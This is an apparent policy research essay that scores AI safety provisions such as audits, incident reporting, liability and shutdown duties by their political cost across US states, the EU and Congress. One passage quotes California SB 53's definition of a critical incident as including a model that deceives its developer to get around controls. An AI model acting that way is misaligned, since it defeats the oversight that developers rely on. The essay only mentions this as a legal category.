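A message can also worry people without moving them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults that scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. The extinction message doesn't seem to hurt allies who work on other issues. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, Hoes and Gilardi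 found that it raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms.

Encode's history is evidence against relying on mass awareness. The group began as a network of student volunteers who could flood a congressional office with calls. Revanur says it moved away from that model because the effort seldom produced political results.

The strongest objection is that awareness also increases opposition. SB 1047 lost votes in the California Senate over the summer of 2024, although Wiener had softened it and both sides had spent three months explaining it. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the later vote should have been easier.

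### Whether an extreme demand helps a moderate one

Some advocates argue that bold demands make smaller ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this the positive radical flank effect. In a discussion under *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, one reader hoped PauseAI would act as an "outrider" for groups that want strict regulation. The effect can also be negative, when the public blames the whole movement for its most extreme members.

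In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate with 1,656. Participants first read about one group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied independently. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

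| First group | Support for the moderate group: animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate group: climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Participants apparently saw the moderate group as less extreme by contrast and identified with it more. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points.

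PauseAI has a bold agenda and peaceful tactics, as in the second row of the table. On this evidence, its demand for a pause does little to help a group that wants audits. The result may also overstate the benefit of radical flanks, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, opponents can also tell the public that the two groups are the same.

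*Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits, 2017) reports six survey experiments in which extreme policy proposals made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and raised support for them. Simpson and colleagues studied support for organisations, but a legislator deciding on an audit clause is judging a policy, as Simonovits's participants were. So a pause proposal could still make audits look moderate, even if it does nothing for the groups that support audits.

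Later experiments on climate protest have had conflicting results. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, more extreme actions lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax and did not help a moderate group by comparison. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which moderates gained support by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got different results from a British experiment and an American one. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* used 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests, and its preliminary results are mildly encouraging for the protesters.

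None of these experiments concerned AI, where the radical flank is small and may not look radical. PauseAI (2026) counted just over 300 people at its February march in London, which it called the largest protest ever specifically about AI. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of US adults favoured a temporary pause and 16 percent opposed it. Most voters prefer safeguards to a pause when a poll offers both, but for the two thirds of people who accept a pause, it can't make audits look moderate by contrast. It might still do so for legislators, who probably see a pause as far more extreme than the public does.

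### Legislators' positions over time

To tell whether a campaign spent capital or built it, researchers would need each legislator's position on the same clause at several dates. Totals aren't enough. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 20 support audits, 20 oppose them and 60 have no position. After a hard-fought bill fails, the figures are 30, 30 and 40. Two very different histories could produce them:

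| Change in position | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who became opponents | 0 | 10 |
| Undecided members who became supporters | 10 | 20 |
| Undecided members who became opponents | 10 | 0 |

In history A, the campaign kept all its supporters, and the undecided split evenly. In history B, it lost half its original supporters and replaced them with new ones, so it both lost and gained political capital.

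The record would also have to include a similar chamber that had no such bill, because events like the Hugging Face attack change minds there too. If audits gained ten supporters in each chamber, the campaign probably didn't cause the gain. Researchers would take the public positions from votes, sponsorships, letters and questions at hearings, and should classify them without knowing how the later bills fared.

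Many legislators never state a position on individual clauses. Advocates and lobbyists could help most here, because they keep private counts of who is for, against or undecided. They could give researchers dated copies on condition that nobody publishes them for some years. The Congress that meets in January 2027 would be a good place to start, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to ask every member again where they stand.

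## Which provisions were cheap and which were costly

No one has yet collected legislators' positions clause by clause, so outsiders can only combine public signs of political cost. Four are available for many provisions: whether the clause survived bargaining, whether opponents specifically objected to it, how it polls once people have heard both sides, and how much its backers weakened it to keep it in the bill. None of these directly measures how much a provision lowered a bill's chances, but a provision that does badly on all four was probably costly.

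### The scoring rule

Each sign gives a provision 0, 1 or 2 points, and more points mean a higher cost.

- **Survival** compares the strongest text on the table with the law that followed, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. A clause gets 0 if every law kept it in some form, 1 if fewer than half lost it, and 2 if half or more did. SB 1047 and SB 53 count as one California bargain, because otherwise a clause that Wiener never repeated after the veto would look like a survivor.
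- **Objections** count the places, including Congress, where a company, trade group or public body criticised that clause or proposed a weaker one: 0 for none found, 1 for one place, 2 for more.
- **Polls** count only if they gave both sides or a real alternative. A lead of 40 points or more gets 0, a smaller lead 1, and a deficit 2.
- **Cuts** record the worst weakening that the clause survived: 0 for nothing visible, 1 for a narrower scope or softer deadline, 2 for losing most of its force. If no law kept the clause, this sign is unknown.

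Complaints about a whole bill don't count as objections to a particular provision. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, a complaint that could apply to any clause. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire RAISE Act with California's text, which doesn't single out a clause either.

A provision's score is the points it received as a percentage of the points possible on its known signs. Only provisions with at least two known signs get a score. The table separates fines from liability for harm, and deployment bars from pauses, because their histories differ. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores from six reruns. One was run with survival counted twice, one without polls, and four with a different one of the four jurisdictions left out each time.

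| Provision | Lost in | Objections in | Two-sided poll (for–against, %) | Worst cut survived | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | 0 of 1 (0) | None found (0) | Unknown | None visible (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Safety plans and reports | 0 of 4 (0) | California (1) | Unknown | Less detail, softer deadline (1) | 33 | 17–33 |
| Incident reporting | 0 of 4 (0) | California (1) | Unknown | Fewer incidents, more time (1) | 33 | 0–33 |
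| Whistleblower protection | 1 of 3 (1) | California (1) | 69–14 (0) | Contractors left out (1) | 38 | 25–50 |
| Pre-release testing | 0 of 2 (0) | California (1) | 71–13 (0) | Developer's own plan replaces set duty (2) | 38 | 13–50 |
| New regulator | 1 of 2 (2) | California (1) | Unknown | None visible (0) | 50 | 0–75 |
| Fines | 0 of 4 (0) | EU, California (2) | Unknown | Reduced by 90% or more (2) | 67 | 50–67 |
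| Third-party audits | 2 of 4 (2) | California, New York, Illinois, Congress (2) | 78 for, other AI (0) | Duty became an option (2) | 75 | 50–100 |
| Shutdown capability | 1 of 1 (2) | California (1) | Unknown | Unknown | 75 | 75–83 |
| Deployment bar | 2 of 3 (2) | Congress (1) | Unknown | Unknown | 75 | 75–83 |
| Liability for harm | 2 of 2 (2) | EU, California (2) | Unknown | Unknown | 100 | 75–100 |
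| Customer checks | 1 of 1 (2) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – | – |
| Licensing | Unknown | Unknown | 65–19 (0) | Unknown | – | – |
| Pause | Unknown | Unknown | 21–66 against safeguards (2) | Unknown | – | – |

Some cells needed judgement. In California, SB 1047's testing duty became a duty to publish and follow a safety plan, which counts here as a severe cut rather than a loss. The EU's AI Office is left out of the regulator row because the drafts don't show whether anyone fought over creating it.

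### The audit, bargain by bargain

In 2023, the Spanish draft of the EU's AI Act required audits of the most powerful models, but the final Act let the Commission decide whether to order outside review. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules in general, so the EU case adds nothing to the objections counted against audits. Audits still get the full 2 points for cuts because the requirement became optional.

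Wiener gave up much of California's 2024 bill but kept its audit rules, which, as Calvin notes, became stricter. Anthropic (2024) complained that these rules preserved some of the enforcement before harm occurs that it had wanted removed. Both houses passed the bill with the audits, and Newsom's veto message didn't mention them.

SB 53's milder audit requirement would have started in 2030, but Wiener deleted it on 5 September 2025, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later. The deletion may have helped win the endorsement, although the same amendments made a dozen other changes. The deletion did not visibly win votes in committee. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the version with audits by 10 votes to 0 and the version without them by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September, according to LegiScan.

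Alex Bores had described New York's RAISE Act as four demands on developers: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, don't fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review before the June 2025 vote, after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, instead says New York first passed this audit requirement and then stripped it after months of negotiation and industry pressure. MultiState's order of events is right, since the bill that reached Governor Hochul had no audit requirement. She never had to decide on audits, so her amendments don't show what she thinks of them.

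On 13 May 2026, Illinois legislators announced a bill requiring third-party safety audits of AI models. The Senate passed it eight days later, 52 to 5, and the House passed it unanimously, WAND reported. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress objected that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

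In Congress, NetChoice attacked the audits in the June 2026 draft, but neither chamber has voted on them.

The audit scores 6 out of 8, with 2 points each for survival, objections and cuts, and 0 for polls. The poll is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence, because it had no questions about frontier models.

Illinois passed an audit requirement no softer than the one California dropped. Its auditors will check the same thing, a developer's compliance with its own published plan, and will start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. The rest of the Illinois package was lighter. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When California's bill still had audits, its threshold was $100 million and its top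 fine was $10 million. Developers may mind an audit less when the fines are lower.

The companies had also changed their position. OpenAI had opposed audits in California the year before, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists were urging states to build a "de facto" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, which may have been part of the bill's appeal to the companies. California's final bill did the same without requiring audits, though, so that concession doesn't explain why the companies changed their position.

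Nine percent of voting senators in Illinois opposed a bill that included audits, compared with 22 percent in California for a bill that did not. The two chambers differ in too many ways to conclude that audits reduce opposition, but a bill can evidently include them without losing many votes.

### The cheap provisions

Public compute scores 0, but this is weak evidence because neither California bill committed any money to it. If a legislature proposed a real sum, compute would compete with schools and hospitals for funding, and its score could change completely.

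Safety plans survived everywhere. Trade groups in California still disliked parts of them, especially the quarterly summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, and worried about trade secrets. In New York, developers no longer have to publish their plans before they release a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Incident reporting was just as easy politically, but in California that is partly because the clause covers so little. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Two require death or injury, and a third requires that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at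 Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known. On a plain reading, only the fourth definition could have required OpenAI to report it.

Whistleblower protection did worse than its reputation suggests. New York legislators dropped it, but Bores said his office thought existing labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's trade groups made a similar argument. If they are right, the loss in New York shows that the clause was redundant, so its true political cost is lower than 38, but it is also worth less. Wiener gave up the part of California's clause that went furthest, protection for outside testers and auditors.

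### The costly provisions

Liability for harm has the highest score, based on two defeats. EU governments let the liability directive die mostly out of indifference. In California, Wiener deliberately removed liability and advertised this, ending a message about SB 53 with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Only the California case is good evidence of a high political cost.

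The deployment bar and the shutdown duty each have only two known signs, so their scores of 75 are less certain than the audit's. Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Congress, the objection to the bar comes from Anthropic, whose draft would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. The company accepts the principle but disputes the procedure. The EU kept a power to withdraw models after release, which suggests that a bar is politically easier when it doesn't delay every launch.

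Licensing has no score because none of these laws or bills would have required developers to hold a government permit. The closest requirement was an auditor's certificate before release, which was briefly in SB 1047 but not in the final text.

The new regulator does not fit the expected pattern. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division in 2024, and SB 53 created no regulator. But New York's final law added an AI office that was not in the bill the legislature passed. The largest developers must each pay a proportional share of its funding. The office is part of the state's financial services department, which can write rules, including new reporting requirements. On paper, it is stronger than the nine-member board in the bill Newsom vetoed, except that it has no authority over whether a developer may release a model.

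### How far the order holds

In all six reruns, every cheap provision scores 50 or lower and every costly one scores 50 or higher. Only the regulator moves from one group to the other. It scores 0 without California and 75 without New York, so its middling score is an average of two opposite results and does not indicate a moderate political cost.

Counting survival twice puts the regulator (63) above fines (50), since every jurisdiction kept fines in some form. Leaving out polls raises the audit's score to 100 and the scores for whistleblower protection and testing to 50. Every scored provision with a two-sided poll got 0 points for that poll, so including polls can only lower a provision's score. Provisions without a two-sided poll don't get this reduction, which probably exaggerates the gap between testing and the shutdown duty.

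Leaving out the EU lowers the audit's score to 50. Illinois then has the only audit requirement that survived, and the record shows no cut to it, so the 2 points for cuts disappear. The drop comes from the scoring rule and reflects no improvement for audits. The audit is among the costly provisions either way, but its place there depends on treating old defeats like recent ones.

The rule can't correct for clauses that sponsors kept out of their bills or for trades nobody recorded. Concessions may also gain less than they appear to. Four days after Wiener's August amendments, which gave up the Frontier Model Division, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker. They acknowledged more flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic construction.

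### Popular clauses and existing practice

Popularity explains little of this order. The audit, the shutdown duty and a power to block dangerous models each had about 80 percent support or more in at least one poll, and all three score 75.

Whether a provision matched existing practice explains more. Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted SB 53 as a way to codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made on safety testing and protocols. Anthropic told legislators much the same. The provisions on safety plans, testing and whistleblower protection all codified, at least in part, what companies already did or the law already required. Their average score is 36, compared with 75 for the three popular clauses that would have imposed something new.

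Audits were new in this sense. NYU Stern finds that some developers' published frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". If an auditor checks a company only against its own plan, the company has a reason to keep the plan vague. The Illinois audit could therefore have little political cost, for the same reason that safety plans did.

Incident reporting is the main exception, because no voluntary scheme seems to have given a state agency incident reports before. Of the provisions that drew little political opposition, it also seems the most likely to change behaviour, at least in New York, where developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in 2027.

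### Prices that changed between 2023 and 2026

The audit's price fell most clearly. Lawmakers made it optional in 2023, dropped it twice in 2025 and enacted it in 2026.

Fines before any harm also became politically easier to pass. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* credits Anthropic with the amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices alone. A year later Anthropic supported SB 53, which let the attorney general fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan even if nobody was hurt. The difference was that SB 53 let each company set the standard it would be judged by, while Anthropic's central worry in 2024 was that the Frontier Model Division would issue prescriptive guidance backed by fines.

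All three states have settled on a $1 million fine for a first violation. A sponsor in a fourth state could probably copy that figure without opposition, but would have to justify asking for $10 million.

Political resistance to a regulator may have weakened too, but the evidence is a single case, New York, where Hochul was bargaining over a whole bill. Resistance to the deployment bar shows no clear trend. New York dropped the bar in 2025, and the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act has not come to a vote.

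### What other ratings measure

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that can score thousands of AI policies on how strongly their wording matches five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The tool doesn't estimate political cost.

The tool cuts each document into overlapping 200-word passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for 31 short descriptions, such as "third-party audits", and records how closely the best-matching passage fits each one. It then weights and combines these matches into a score for each goal. In the safety and security score, testing counts for 25 percent; incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight for 15 percent each; and audits, whistleblower protection and physical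 safety for 10 percent each. The EU AI Act scores 61 on safety and security and 53 on national security.

Carvão and colleagues say that the tool measures whether a law covers a topic, not what the law does about it. A clause that requires audits and a clause that forbids states to require them could both score well on audits. If deleting an audit clause lowered a bill's match on that line from 60 to 45, the bill's safety score would fall by only 1.5 points, even though negotiators in California and New York thought that deletion worth making.

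The weights come partly from how often topics appear in 91 selected policies and partly from the views of 24 experts, who found numerical weights too abstract to criticise. This also casts doubt on the scores above, so the reruns matter more than any single figure. Six commercial language models given the same scoring task produced widely different results. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, two of them scored antitrust at 100 and industrial policy near zero, while the tool scored them at 50 and 39.

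*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closer to an overall assessment of each policy. The researchers rewrite scenarios of harm as if a policy were in force, then ask members of the public to rate how severe and widespread the harm is in the original and rewritten versions. A panel drawn from the research team gives each policy an expected cost from 1 to 3 and marks some as "nonviable", for instance because a democracy could not carry them out without violating free speech. That label would rule out a ban on false news, but it would not distinguish an audit requirement that failed in Sacramento from one that passed in Springfield, since both were lawful and workable.

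Both methods describe what a policy is about or what it might achieve. A backer also needs that information, because whether to keep a politically costly clause depends on how much it adds to the law's value. The simulation's before-and-after ratings are at least an attempt to estimate this.
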